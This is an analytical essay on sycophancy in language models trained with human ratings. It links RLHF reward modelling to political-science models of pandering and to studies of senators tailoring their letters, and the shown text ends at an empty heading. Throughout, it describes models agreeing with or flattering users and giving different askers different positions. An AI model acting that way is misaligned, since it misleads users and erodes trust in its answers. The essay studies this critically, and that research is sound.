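# Approval-Optimized Persuasion in Language Models Trained on Human Ratings

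## Human ratings as a training target, and what counts as pandering

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers train it in two broad stages, pretraining and post-training. During pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text. It can then continue a passage but often fails to answer a question. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", one pretrained model from Meta gave George W. Bush's name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and an executive order, along with scraps of web metadata. A model that had also been post-trained answered in two sentences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses this comparison to show how much of what people recognize as an assistant comes from post-training.

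Part of post-training relies on people's judgments about which answer is better. People may prefer an answer because it is correct or clear, but also because it is what they hoped to hear. Candidates for office face a similar test, and political scientists have studied how it affects them. Their work suggests asking whether training on approval produces a model that behaves like a candidate who gives each audience a different answer.

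### From a comparison to a trained model

The standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Some projects also ask how strong the preference is. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used an eight-point scale with no tie option in its early work, but Lambert notes that it reduced each rating to "A beat B" before training. Raters only compare the two answers, so a comparison counts as usable data even if both answers are wrong. The training signal doesn't include the rater's reasons.

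Developers then fit a reward model to a large collection of these choices. It is usually a language model altered to output a single number, a score, for any prompt and answer. In the common Bradley-Terry version, the scores have to reproduce the raters' choices through this formula:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the rater has a 50% chance of picking A. If A leads by one point, the chance is about 73%, and if it leads by three points, about 95%. Fitting the model means adjusting it until these percentages match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The fitted model predicts approval, so accuracy affects its predictions only to the extent that raters noticed it and preferred it.

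In the last step the language model writes many answers to sample prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model toward the kind of answer that scored well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the target in its usual form, which in words is:

maximize (average reward) − (1/β) × (divergence from the starting model)

The divergence term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they began, and β sets how hard training pushes for reward. Developers penalize divergence because the reward model only approximates what they care about, and a model pushed too hard for reward learns to score well on the reward model instead of doing what they want. Developers can also leave the language model unchanged, sample several answers from it and show the user the one with the highest reward score.

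Hired raters now supply only part of the training signal. Other language models do much of the judging, largely because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and an AI judgment costs under a cent. As a rule of thumb, he considers human data noisy but not very biased, and AI judgments consistent but systematically biased. Ordinary users also contribute by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes adding those clicks as a reward signal in a GPT-4o update, which the company began rolling back three days after releasing it in April 2025. OpenAI also tests new versions on small groups of users and looks at their clicks and side-by-side preferences before a launch, so user approval can influence which model is released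 as well as how it is trained.

The term *approval signal* covers all these human judgments, whether developers use them to train a model or to choose between models. An AI judge's score is a substitute for an approval signal. In mathematics and programming, developers often need neither, since software can check whether an answer is right. No such check exists for how much tax the rich ought to pay.

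### One tax question, two askers

That question appears in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how the company's models should behave. A user asks, "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" The answer OpenAI approves gives the case for an increase (revenue for health care, education and infrastructure, and an argument from fairness), then the case against (weaker investment, slower growth, money moving abroad), and closes by naming the goals a decision has to balance.

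Suppose two people ask it, and one mentions being a progressive, the other a conservative. Each has given an *identity cue*, which is information about who the user is, with no opinion on the question. If the progressive had added that the rich pay far too little, that would have been an *opinion cue*. The model tells the progressive that the case for higher taxes is strong, and tells the conservative that higher taxes would do more harm than good. This is *position-tailoring*, giving different audiences different positions on the same question. In a milder form, both users read that the matter is disputed, but one gets three paragraphs on schools and hospitals and the other gets three on investment. Either answer might look respectable alone, so a reader has to compare both to see the tailoring.

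*Approval* is a favorable judgment, either a rater's choice or a user's thumbs-up, and it does not require agreement. A conservative can rate an answer highly because it states the opposing case fairly. If raters always judged answers this way, there would be little reason to worry about training on approval.

*Persuasion* means changing what people believe or do by what one tells them, and it can go directly against an audience's wishes. In another Model Spec example, a user writes, "Taxes are bad. Change my mind," and OpenAI wants the model to argue for taxes, which is persuasion without flattery. Conversely, an answer that flatters a convinced progressive may change no belief, though it may harden one. Approval-optimized persuasion occurs when an answer changes or entrenches a belief and was shaped by training on what listeners liked. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and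 colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models affect users' beliefs through selective emphasis and framing even where they never explicitly agree.

*Pandering* comes from the study of politics, where it has a stricter meaning than in everyday speech. Snyder (2011), writing for Stanford's business school, retells an example used by the political economist Kenneth Shotts. In 1950, Governor Earl Warren of California faced a hard reelection fight over alleged Communist influence and proposed a law requiring every state employee to swear a loyalty oath. Seven months earlier he had denounced a similar oath for University of California faculty. His later writings show that he thought the law violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably not work, but polls showed that the public was frightened and favored anti-Communist legislation. For Shotts and his coauthors, a policymaker panders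 by choosing what voters believe is best for them while knowing that something else would serve them better. A politician who follows public opinion without having better information is not pandering in this sense.

Suppose a progressive asks a model how much a proposed tax would raise and mentions a hoped-for figure. The model raises its estimate to match, although it gives a lower one, with sound reasons, when the question leaves the figure out. This would be pandering even without a second audience, just as Warren pandered to a whole state at once. A speaker can also tailor a position without pandering if the speaker has no better information to go against, as may be the case when the question depends on values.

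AI researchers mostly call pandering *sycophancy*. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits the popular definition to Sharma and colleagues: a model's tendency to match the user's beliefs at the expense of truth. Shapira and colleagues include agreement at the expense of "sound judgment" as well as factual accuracy. They also count agreement with a stance the user only implies, for instance by asking why so-called experts lie about climate change. A workable definition has to include flattery too, so sycophancy here means a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when the facts or the user's interest call for something else.

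Shapira and colleagues' mathematical measure counts only agreement with a *false* stance. That makes the quantity clear-cut, but the two opposite answers about taxing the wealthy would both score zero, because neither user holds a belief that anyone can show to be false. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants that remember their users, separates sycophancy about facts from sycophancy about values, where a model takes the user's side in moral or social dilemmas whatever the circumstances. Tailoring positions on political questions is mostly sycophancy about values, so a test that looks only for errors will miss it.

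### Where adaptation ends

Much of what an assistant does to suit its user is harmless or helpful. It can explain a marginal tax rate using a nurse's salary for one person and a small firm's profits for another. It can write "estate tax" or "inheritance tax", be brief when asked, and take a user's word about their own experience. Li and colleagues propose classing an answer as sycophantic only if it meets three requirements. First, the user has given a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a self-description. Second, the answer has moved toward that cue in substance, not just in politeness, tone or style. Third, the move has weakened what they call epistemic integrity, for example by leaving a premise unexamined or omitting a caveat or a relevant alternative. A model that revises its answer because the user supplied good evidence meets the first two requirements but not the third, so the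 rule rightly doesn't count the revision as sycophancy.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, draw nearly the same line, but they start with the cases in which agreement is right because the user's claim is valid, the preference is genuine or the experience deserves acknowledgment. They call the rest *inappropriate agreement*, meaning endorsement of a claim that should have been corrected, qualified or resisted. Their grading scheme puts claims rooted in faith or moral values in a separate category, so that no one has to mark them true or false.

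A simple check for the tax question is to swap the two answers. If the progressive and the conservative would each get the same conclusion, main reasons and sense of what people dispute from the other's answer as from their own, only the presentation has adapted. Some answers fail this check without pandering. The correct answer to "Would this raise my taxes?" depends on the asker's income. A conservative who requests the best case against a tax increase should also get it, and OpenAI tells its models to fulfill such requests for positions anywhere on the spectrum of opinion.

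Pandering is harder to identify when a question depends on values. If a user writes "I care more about equality than about growth; should taxes go up?", an answer that reasons from that premise does what the user asked. Writing only "I'm a progressive" doesn't supply such a premise. Party labels are a poor guide to what a particular person thinks about a particular tax, and a model that silently fills in the values also hides the fact that its conclusion depends on them. These are reasons not to infer the user's values from a label, even if a good adviser might infer a client's values to spare them from spelling them out. The model could instead write "if equality matters more to you than growth, then…" and be just as helpful. One-sided emphasis raises a similar problem. Under OpenAI's document, deliberately withholding information is misleading when that information would materially change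 the user's understanding, and an answer about taxes that omits the opposing case comes close to that if the user never asked for advocacy. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, partly to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

Any rule for drawing this boundary still requires judgment. Li and colleagues have tried theirs on only 48 examples and call the results preliminary. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) discuss a common kind of test in which researchers give the model an invented user profile and check whether its answers change. They warn that such tests can misclassify ordinary personalization as sycophancy.

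### Four conditions for candidate-like behavior

A model resembles a candidate who tells each crowd what it wants to hear when four conditions hold together.

Pandering requires that approval bring a reward. A candidate gains votes, and a model gains a higher score in training or a better chance of release. Without such a reward, a model's answers might still vary with the asker. Text by and for conservatives tends to continue in a conservative vein, and a model could reproduce that pattern from pretraining alone. That would be imitation, and changing how raters judge answers would not necessarily stop it.

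The speaker can tell audiences apart. A model can do this only from its input text, which may include a self-description, a loaded phrase, or a stored profile from earlier conversations. A speaker without such information can still please the average listener, as Warren did, but cannot please two opposed listeners separately.

One condition for pandering is that the answer to the same question changes with the audience. The conclusion may change, or the selection of reasons may leave each audience with a different impression. A change in vocabulary alone does not meet this condition.

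A candidate who promises a tax increase in one town and a tax cut in the next is in trouble once both towns read the same newspaper. Chatbot users usually talk to the model one at a time and don't compare its answers. RLHF doesn't compare answers across users either. The reward model scores one prompt and one answer, and a rater comparing two replies to a progressive never sees what a conservative got. The training target given above has no term for consistency between users, so two contradictory answers can both get top scores.

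None of the four requires intent. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so if agreeable answers score well, they become more likely without any plan to deceive. The vocabulary tends to obscure this. Batzner and colleagues point out that the Greek word behind "sycophant" came to describe people who used false accusations for personal advantage, and that it presumes a human agent with a motive. They suggest "response alignment" as a more neutral term where researchers have measured only the model's output.

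Warren had put his own view on the record seven months before he changed course, but it is less clear that a language model has a view of its own to betray. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of ten models, concludes that a model's political stance is not fixed but depends on the interaction with the user. On factual questions, the answer a model gives when the prompt contains no hint of what the user hopes for is a reasonable substitute for a private conviction. If that answer is right and adding the hint makes it wrong, the model had the better information available and answered against it. This substitute is weaker on questions of value, because even a bare question may carry signs of who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that standard audits of models' politics pick up this kind of accommodation. A researcher can still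 ask the tax question twice, once as each user, and compare the answers.

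## Why an adviser judged by approval repeats what its audience believes

An audience can reward agreement even if it doesn't enjoy flattery. In models built by economists and political scientists, listeners who want only good advice, and who reason correctly about who is likely to give it, still favor advisers who repeat the listeners' existing beliefs. This happens because most people can't check an expert's answer when they hear it. They have to judge the expert partly by how plausible the answer sounds, and it sounds more plausible when it fits what they already believe.

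Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro argue in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) that a newspaper that wants a reputation for quality has a reason to slant its reports toward what its readers expect. A reader who considers cold fusion very unlikely, and then reads that scientists have achieved it, will reasonably suspect that the newspaper has poor sources. The newspaper therefore has a reason to slant its reports even though doing so can leave everyone worse off, including the newspaper itself.

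### The price of an unwelcome answer

Suppose an evaluator is 80% sure of some claim A, such as that a proposed tax would raise more than ten billion dollars. She asks an adviser about A, and thinks the adviser is equally likely to be good or poor. A good adviser's evidence points the right way 90% of the time, and a poor adviser's 50% of the time. The evaluator assumes that both types report what their evidence indicates.

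A good adviser will then say "A" 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and a poor one 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, hearing "A" raises her belief that the adviser is good from 50% to 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50), or about 60%. Hearing "not A" lowers it to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50), or about 34%. Her inference is correct because she is usually right about such claims, so good advisers agree with her more often than poor ones do.

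Suppose an adviser is good, knows it, and has evidence against A. Combined with the 80% starting probability of A, that evidence makes "not A" 69% likely (0.18 / 0.26). The honest answer is "not A", but giving it lowers the adviser's reputation by about 25 points unless the truth comes out in time.

| What the evaluator has to go on | Her belief that the adviser is good |
|---|---|
| "A", truth still unknown | 60% |
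| "Not A", truth still unknown | 34% |
| Either answer, and it was right | 64% |
| Either answer, and it was wrong | 17% |

If the truth always came out before she made up her mind, honesty would leave the adviser with an average of 50% (a 69% chance of the higher figure and a 31% chance of the lower one). Saying "A" would leave only 31%. Write *t* for the probability that the truth comes out first, and suppose the adviser cares only about her final opinion:

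honest answer: 34 × (1 − t) + 50 × t

agreeable answer: 60 × (1 − t) + 31 × t

The honest answer does better only when *t* is above about 58%. That threshold rises with the evaluator's initial confidence in A, from about 19% at 60% confidence to about 74% at 85%. People with firm opinions are therefore the hardest to correct, even when they are willing to listen.

A poor adviser gains by saying "A" whatever the value of *t*, because the evaluator's 80% is the best information either of them has, so this isn't pandering in the strict sense.

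### If the evaluator expects pandering

This assumes that she takes reports as sincere. Suppose she expects nearly every adviser to say "A" regardless of the evidence. She then learns nothing from hearing "A", and her belief that the adviser is good stays at 50%. Only the few advisers who always report honestly now say "not A", and the earlier arithmetic still applies to them, so hearing it lowers her belief by 16 points, to 34%. An adviser who says "A" and turns out to be wrong no longer loses standing, because almost every adviser made the same mistake. Even if the truth is certain to come out, a good adviser who dissents can expect to end up at just under 50%, which is no better than agreeing, so universal pandering can sustain itself even when everyone knows about it.

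If the evaluator suspects only poor advisers of agreeing automatically, "not A" would prove an adviser good, and "A" would lower her belief that the adviser is good to about 43%. Poor advisers would then have a reason to dissent occasionally to look independent. If the truth never comes out, the reward for agreeing disappears once poor advisers say "A" as often as good ones do, 74% of the time. So a wary evaluator can remove the incentive to pander, but only if she correctly judges which advisers pander and how often.

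### An incumbent before an election

Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts set out the standard political version in *Leadership and Pandering* (2001). The adviser is an incumbent who chooses between two policies, one of which voters already favor. The incumbent has private information about which policy would serve voters better. More competent incumbents have better information, but voters cannot observe competence. Voters see the choice, may learn how it turned out, and then decide between the incumbent and a challenger.

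In an election, what matters is whether voters think the incumbent more likely to be competent than the challenger. Using the figures in the table, suppose they think the challenger 50% likely to be competent. They put an incumbent who made the popular choice at 60%, so that incumbent wins unless the choice proves wrong. An incumbent who made the unpopular choice is at 34% and loses unless it proves right. In later work that Snyder describes, Shotts and Scott Ashworth call this an "asymmetric burden of proof". Under it, an incumbent who cares only about winning should follow the evidence only if *t* is above about 72%.

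The incentive disappears when the challenger is weak enough or strong enough. Against a weak challenger at 30%, the incumbent wins with either choice unless it proves wrong. If the challenger is strong, at 62%, the incumbent wins only with a choice that proves right. In both cases the incumbent's best strategy is to follow the evidence, since that gives the best chance of being right. An unpopular decision can therefore raise the chance of reelection for a politician who is behind, because a popular choice that barely changes voters' opinion doesn't help.

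In *Political Machinations* (Chipman, 2016), an article for Stanford's business school, Shotts explains that newly elected leaders can risk an unpopular policy because voters have time to see it work. As the election approaches, voters are less likely to see results in time and pandering becomes more attractive, and Shotts worries most about close races. His example is free trade, which economists tend to favor and voters tend to distrust, and which politicians support less as an election nears.

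In *Agency Problems in Political Science* (2022), the political scientist Saba Devdariani finds a similar pattern after adding luck to the model. The motivating case is the fall of Georgia's currency in late 2014, which hurt households with dollar debts and turned them against a government that could have done little to stop it. Voters in this version feel how well off they are but can't separate the effect of policy from that of such a shock, while the politician sees the shock coming. A very large shock decides the election by itself, so the politician has no reason to pander. When the shock is small, the best way to win is to choose the policy most likely to work. The politician panders only when the shock is medium-sized. If the shock is bad, pandering is a gamble by someone who would otherwise probably lose, and if it is good, pandering protects the politician in case they have misread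 the evidence.

The 2001 model also allows the opposite distortion, known as "fake leadership," in which a politician chooses an unpopular policy against the voters' interest in order to look bold and well informed. Fake leadership arises under narrower conditions than ordinary pandering because it requires voters to learn about the results of the two policies at different rates. An adviser can likewise be contrarian to win approval.

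### Showing whose side one is on

In the models discussed so far, the audience doubts the speaker's competence. In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), by the economists Maskin and Tirole, the audience doubts the speaker's loyalty instead. Every official in their model knows which of two actions would serve the voters. Some want what the voters want, and others want the opposite, perhaps to please an interest group.

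Suppose a voter is 80% sure that the popular action is right and has no idea whether the official shares her aims. If officials did what they preferred, the popular action would raise her belief that the official shares her aims to 80%, and the unpopular one would cut it to 20%. That penalty is harsher than in the competence example, and it falls even on fully informed officials who share her aims. People who hear an unwelcome claim from a stranger often wonder about the stranger's politics before the evidence, and on this account they have some reason to.

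Officials in the model want a legacy, which they get by taking the action they prefer, and they also want to stay in office. Let δ be the value of staying in office divided by the value of getting one's way now, and let *q* be the probability that voters learn before the election whether the action was right. Maskin and Tirole show that all officials can settle on the popular action, whatever they know, when

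δ × (1 − 2q) > 1

If an official values staying in office twice as much as getting their way (δ = 2), this "full pandering" can happen only when *q* is below 25%. Under full pandering, voters get the decision they would have made themselves and learn nothing about the official.

Faster feedback stops this and can also improve decisions. Once δ × q exceeds 1, which here means *q* above 50%, there is an equilibrium in which every official takes the action that is best for the voters, including officials who would rather not. Maskin and Tirole call this forward-looking pandering, because the official is courting the voters of the near future, who may know how things turned out. When *q* is between 25% and 50%, sympathetic officials follow the evidence, and hostile ones sometimes do the right thing when it is also popular. A desire to please can therefore produce good or worthless decisions,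 depending on what the audience will know when it judges.

In Maskin and Tirole's model, if learning the facts takes resources, an official facing reelection has less reason to learn them, since acting on them might lose her the job. She has more reason to spend money on opinion polls. An official who cannot be voted out would spend nothing on polls, because in the model the public's opinion has no bearing on which action is best. Maskin and Tirole concede that this may overstate the case against elections, since in practice the public's views can contain useful information.

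Evidence from American courts suggests that officials respond to whoever can remove them. Maskin and Tirole cite work by Timothy Besley and Abigail Payne, who found more employment-discrimination charges in states where judges face reelection. Besley and Payne attribute this to the judges' incentives rather than to the kind of person who gets elected. Their finding doesn't show that the judges knew their popular rulings were wrong, which the strict definition of pandering requires.

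### When the boss's opinion is the measure of the work

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), by the economist Canice Prendergast, applies the problem to the workplace. In the paper, a firm wants a worker to put effort into finding something out but cannot measure the result objectively. It has to rely on a supervisor's subjective evaluation, so the worker's pay depends on how the findings compare with what the supervisor thinks.

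Suppose a worker is estimating next year's sales and earns more the closer the report comes to the supervisor's own estimate. A worker with no idea what the supervisor thinks should report honestly, because both are estimating the same number and the worker's own finding is the best available guess at the supervisor's. But if the worker's research points to 140 units and the supervisor has let slip a figure of 100, the most profitable report under the same pay scheme lies somewhere between the two. An *opinion cue* in a user's question gives a chatbot this kind of hint.

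Prendergast treats the desire to conform as a side effect of motivating people to work. Tying pay more closely to the supervisor's judgment gives the worker more reason to gather information, but also to slant it toward what the supervisor believes. Firms may therefore do better without incentive pay, accepting less effort to keep reports honest. Conformity also makes decisions more likely to stay with the people at the top, because reports from below are less informative than they seem.

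This trade-off may be avoidable. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that a better-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can get the worker both to make the effort and to report the truth. If they are right, subjective evaluation creates yes-men only when people are rewarded in particular ways.

An adviser can also have a reason to pander when no reputation or pay is at stake. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows how good several projects are and wants the listener to accept one. The listener can reject them all, but the two otherwise want the same thing. When rejecting them all is moderately attractive, the adviser leans toward recommending the project that looks better to the listener, even if both would gain more from another. A chatbot user can likewise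 reject advice by ignoring the answer or asking a different chatbot.

### What the audience bothers to check

So far we have treated the chance of learning the truth as fixed, but people also decide what to look into. *Voter attention and electoral accountability* (Devdariani and Hirsch, 2023) extends the 2001 model by letting voters, after they see the policy, make an effort to find out whether it worked. When finding out takes moderate effort, voters generally look harder at a policy they had expected to be bad than at one they had expected to be good.

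This uneven attention can help an honest politician, because someone who makes a correct but unpopular choice has a better chance of being proved right. It can also do harm, because an incumbent with a strong reputation may play it safe by choosing the policy that nobody will examine, while one with a weak reputation may gamble on the policy that draws attention. According to Devdariani, voters' freedom to choose what to check can cause or worsen pandering, but it never produces fake leadership.

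Fallible checking can also encourage pandering. Ashworth and Shotts studied commentators who try to be accurate but are sometimes wrong. A politician who fears that a commentator will mistakenly condemn a good but unpopular policy may choose the popular one instead. As Snyder recounts, a press that criticizes only clear blunders can sometimes give the politician more freedom to do the right thing. A well-informed press still reduces pandering on average, so this is a reason to make checking accurate, not to reduce it.

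### How well raters fit the models

Rating a chatbot's answer resembles these models most closely in its timing. A rater picks between two answers on the spot, while the revenue from a new tax shows up in the accounts a year or more later. Unless the rater can research such a question, the chance of learning the truth before judging is close to zero, whereas honesty in the worked example required a chance of 58%. For code that software can run and test, the chance is close to 100%. No later discovery will settle a pure question of values.

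A rater can favor answers that match her beliefs without forming an opinion about the adviser. If she is 80% sure of A and sees two equally well-argued answers, one for A and one against, she will choose the one for A because she thinks it is more likely to be correct. She may be following an instruction to prefer accuracy.

Comparing two answers is also somewhat like the close race that worries Shotts. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a one-point advantage for agreeing with the rater raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 73% when the two answers are otherwise equal. If the answer already leads by three points, the same advantage raises it only from 95% to 98%. Agreement therefore matters most when the rater sees little other difference between the answers.

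The politicians and advisers in these models work out what their audience will think of them, whereas RLHF can make agreeable answers more common without any such calculation. The theory's account of the evaluator still applies to RLHF, and it explains why a careful and well-meaning person might give agreeable answers higher marks.

Elections also have a safeguard that ordinary preference training lacks. A politician may make an unpopular decision today because voters will know more in two years. A rater's choice usually enters the training data once, and no one revises it when more facts emerge. Forward-looking pandering, the useful kind in Maskin and Tirole's model, requires a judgment made late enough to take the results into account.

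Adding a second judge helps only if that judge is held to a standard other than approval. Maskin and Tirole suggest that the bodies that audit elected officials are mostly unelected partly because a monitor who also needed votes might pander too, and so do little to expose anyone else. An AI judge that has learned to predict which answers people like is in much the same position as an elected auditor, while an AI judge that compares answers with reliable records is closer to an independent auditor.

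These models also assume a single audience with one prior opinion. If two users are each 80% sure of opposite claims about a tax, an adviser seeking approval does best by giving them opposite answers. Maskin and Tirole remark that pandering to several audiences may be difficult, as when elected officials have to negotiate abroad while pleasing voters at home. Pandering is easier when the adviser can send each audience a private message, a case that other models examine.

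## What politicians do when audiences disagree

Elected officials often answer one person at a time. A senator's office gets mail from people who want opposite things from the same bill, and those people have little chance to compare the replies. An official could therefore, at little risk, tell each side what it hopes to hear.

### Two letters to every senator

In 2007 a comprehensive immigration bill failed in the US Senate when its supporters lost a vote on cloture, the motion to end debate. Grose, Malhotra and Van Houweling (2015), in *Explaining Explanations*, used the dispute to run an experiment on senators. They arranged for all 100 to receive two letters, one in favor of immigration reform and one against it, each from a constituent in the senator's home state. Every senator received the same text for a given side. This let the researchers compare two replies from the same office.

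This is close to asking a chatbot the same question twice while posing as two different people. The letters gave the senators a cue about the writer's opinion and little else.

Senators were as likely to answer constituents who disagreed with them as those who agreed, and as likely to say how they had voted. But they added different information depending on the constituent's view. A senator who had voted for cloture would acknowledge it to an opponent of immigration, then bring up support for tougher enforcement or amendments to spend more on border security. One who had voted against cloture would acknowledge that to a supporter of reform, then describe efforts to reunite families or admit more skilled workers. Grose and colleagues call this *compensating*. When the constituent agreed with the vote, a senator could reinforce it by mentioning other actions in the same direction.

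Most senators tailored their replies, although some sent nearly the same letter to both people, according to *Neil Malhotra*, a Stanford business school article about one of the researchers (Chipman, 2015). Those who tailored generally kept their stated position and changed the emphasis, which is the milder kind of position-tailoring. They probably held back because the vote was public. A constituent could look it up, and a rival could use a senator's false account of it in the next campaign. A chatbot has no voting record that a user could check its answer against.

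The researchers then tested how such letters affect readers. They randomly assigned people to read either a tailored or an untailored letter, both based on senators' actual replies. Readers said whether they agreed with the senator on immigration, how favorably they viewed the senator, and how likely they would be to vote for the senator. They also had to recall how the senator had voted, which every letter stated.

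People were more likely to support a senator whose letter was tailored to their views, especially if they disagreed with the senator's vote. Tailoring also affected memory more than the researchers had expected. Nearly everyone who read an untailored letter identified the vote correctly, but tailoring cut that accuracy almost in half. Neil Malhotra told Chipman that a few sentences on border control or visas reduced it to "a coin flip".

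So a letter can state a position truthfully and still leave the reader believing the opposite. But the readers in this experiment had only the letter, while real constituents may also hear from newspapers and opponents. Immigration also made this misunderstanding more likely because it did not divide neatly along liberal and conservative lines. A senator could plausibly hold some views that each side liked, and readers could infer less from a senator's party than they could have on many other questions.

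Malhotra suspects that politicians also arrange their votes to produce this kind of material. A senator can vote for a bill but against ending the filibuster blocking it, and then has a vote to show people on each side.

### How true statements can win over opposite sides

*Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how a candidate can win the votes of people who want opposite things without telling either group anything false. Campaigns have long sent private messages to particular groups. In 1960, John F. Kennedy's campaign used African American churches to distribute two million copies of a pamphlet about his support for civil rights. In 2004, George W. Bush's campaign wrote to evangelical households about his opposition to gay marriage.

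In the model, a challenger runs against a status quo that everyone knows. Only he knows what would happen if he won. He can't make false claims about it, but he can mislead voters by leaving things out. His description can be as vague as he likes, as long as it includes the truth. If he would cut a tax by three points, he may say "a cut of between one and five points" but not "a rise".

The numbers in Titova's example could stand for percentage-point changes in the top tax rate. Voters think the challenger's plan could be anything from a ten-point cut to a ten-point rise, with every value equally likely. One group most wants a two-point cut and another a four-point rise, and the challenger needs both groups' votes to win. A voter's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance between the outcome and what she wants, so if the rate stays the same, dissatisfaction is 4 in the first group and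 16 in the second.

Suppose the plan lies between a four-point cut and a two-point rise. The challenger gives this range to voters who want a cut. He tells voters who want a rise that the plan lies between a four-point cut and an eight-point rise, which is also true.

| | Voters who want a 2-point cut | Voters who want a 4-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| What the challenger tells them | From a 4-point cut to a 2-point rise | From a 4-point cut to an 8-point rise |
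| Dissatisfaction if the rate stays the same | 4 | 16 |
| Expected dissatisfaction with the challenger | 4 | 16 |
| The same, after reading both messages | 4 | 28 |

Each message contains just enough good news to make the challenger as attractive as the status quo, and indifferent voters in the model choose the challenger. Both groups therefore support him whenever his plan falls within that six-point range. The full range is twenty points wide, so he wins 30% of the time.

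If he has to send everyone the same message, he never wins. A voter whose preferred change is *v* supports the challenger only if

2 × v × (average change she expects) ≥ (average squared change she expects)

The right-hand side is positive unless she is certain that nothing will change, so the average change she expects must be in the direction she wants. Voters who have seen the same messages expect the same average change, which can't be both a cut and a rise.

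The voters in this model know the challenger's strategy and draw the correct conclusion from what they are told. Yet whenever he wins with a plan to change the rate, one group has voted to move it in the opposite direction from the one it wanted, and would have been better off with the status quo.

Private messages can reverse the result of an election. If 30% of voters want a cut, 40% want no change and 30% want a rise, the existing rate beats every alternative in an open contest, because any change loses the middle group and one of the others. With private messages, the challenger can win both groups that want a change, which gives a 60% majority. Polarization makes this easier, because people who are unhappier with the status quo will accept a wider range of alternatives. If the voters who want a rise would like five points instead of four, the challenger's chance of winning goes up from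 30% to 34%.

Titova concludes that publishing all campaign advertisements would be the most effective remedy. The challenger could still be vague in public, so voters might still make mistakes, but they would all have the same information. As the last row of the table shows, this works because voters who want a rise and see the other group's message learn that the plan can't be a rise of more than two points, and they go back to the status quo.

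The result depends on several conditions. Titova (2024), in an earlier draft of *Targeted Advertising in Elections*, names two: information must not spread between the groups, and people must vote to express support for an option, without reasoning about when their own vote would decide the outcome. A voter who did reason that way would realize that her vote matters only if the other side has also found something to like, which would make her wary. The challenger must also be the only one sending private messages. Titova cites earlier work in which evenly matched candidates can all advertise and the truth still comes out. Finally, the messages must be verifiable. If the challenger could say anything, voters would discount what he said, and private messages would no longer win him these elections.

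Titova mentions an exception to the last condition that resembles the senators' letters. When a policy has several parts, a speaker whose claims can't be checked may still gain from private messages by talking about a different part to each audience. The senators did much the same with border security and family reunification. Their readers were also easier to mislead than the voters in the model, since many of them were wrong about a vote they had just read about.

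An assistant trained on ratings has no majority to assemble, because each answer earns its reward separately.

### When an appeal misses its audience

Private messages help a candidate only if they persuade the people who receive them, and there is less evidence that they do than campaign spending might suggest. *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2013) reports several survey experiments in which voters rarely preferred an appeal aimed at their own group to a general one. Voters outside the group penalized the candidate enough to cancel any gain from the appeal.

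An early version of the research, *When Pandering is Not Persuasive* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2011), describes one of these experiments in detail. In October 2010, 2,500 Americans read about a congressional candidate named Williams. Each description identified him as a Democrat or a Republican and had him promise to "work hard on behalf of" the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives, with the party and group chosen at random. Respondents then rated how likely they were to vote for him, from 0 to 100.

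When Williams promised to work for the middle class, his average rating was near the middle of the scale, whichever party he belonged to. When he promised to work for a narrower group instead, his rating fell to about 30 for most groups. The exception was religious conservatives, for whom the same promise earned him an average of 40.5 as a Republican and 23.4 as a Democrat. Among born-again Christians, a Republican did significantly better by appealing to religious conservatives than by appealing to the middle class. A targeted appeal can therefore succeed when the group already regards the politician as an ally.

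The experiment measured the backlash better than the benefit. Only about 7% of respondents belonged to a union, and about 7% were Hispanic. The researchers also excluded the third of the sample who answered "not sure". That leaves perhaps 15 union members for each of the eight versions of Williams, too few to detect anything but a large effect. The general appeal also wasn't neutral, because nearly every respondent belonged to "the middle class". Hersh and Schaffner cite a poll in which 86% of Americans placed themselves in the middle class or just above or below it.

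These results don't contradict the senators' letters, because the two studies tested different things. Williams promised to serve a group, and a voter outside it could reasonably infer that he would put other people first. The senators were answering someone who had already stated an opinion, and they offered some agreement on the same subject.

*Costly Values* (Peterson and Simonovits, 2017) poses a closer challenge. It tests whether a politician can make up for an unwelcome position on taxes by giving the right reasons for it. Two survey experiments varied whether the politician justified the position with evidence or with values. The changes in support were small, and the paper concludes that such targeted justifications have limited benefits and potentially real drawbacks. These results may differ from those for the senators' letters because a justification only gives people reasons for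 a policy they dislike, while the letters told readers about other things the senator had done that they would like. It may also be harder to blur one's position on taxes than it was on immigration in 2007.

Campaigns seem to know that an appeal can offend people it wasn't meant for. Hersh and Schaffner cite a study in which Sunshine Hillygus and Todd Shields analyzed political mail that a random sample of Americans had received and logged. Candidates were more likely to discuss divisive social issues in the mail than in television advertisements, which anyone might see. Here too, the private and public messages differed in subject, which doesn't require a candidate to take two positions on the same issue.

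### Giving everyone the same message

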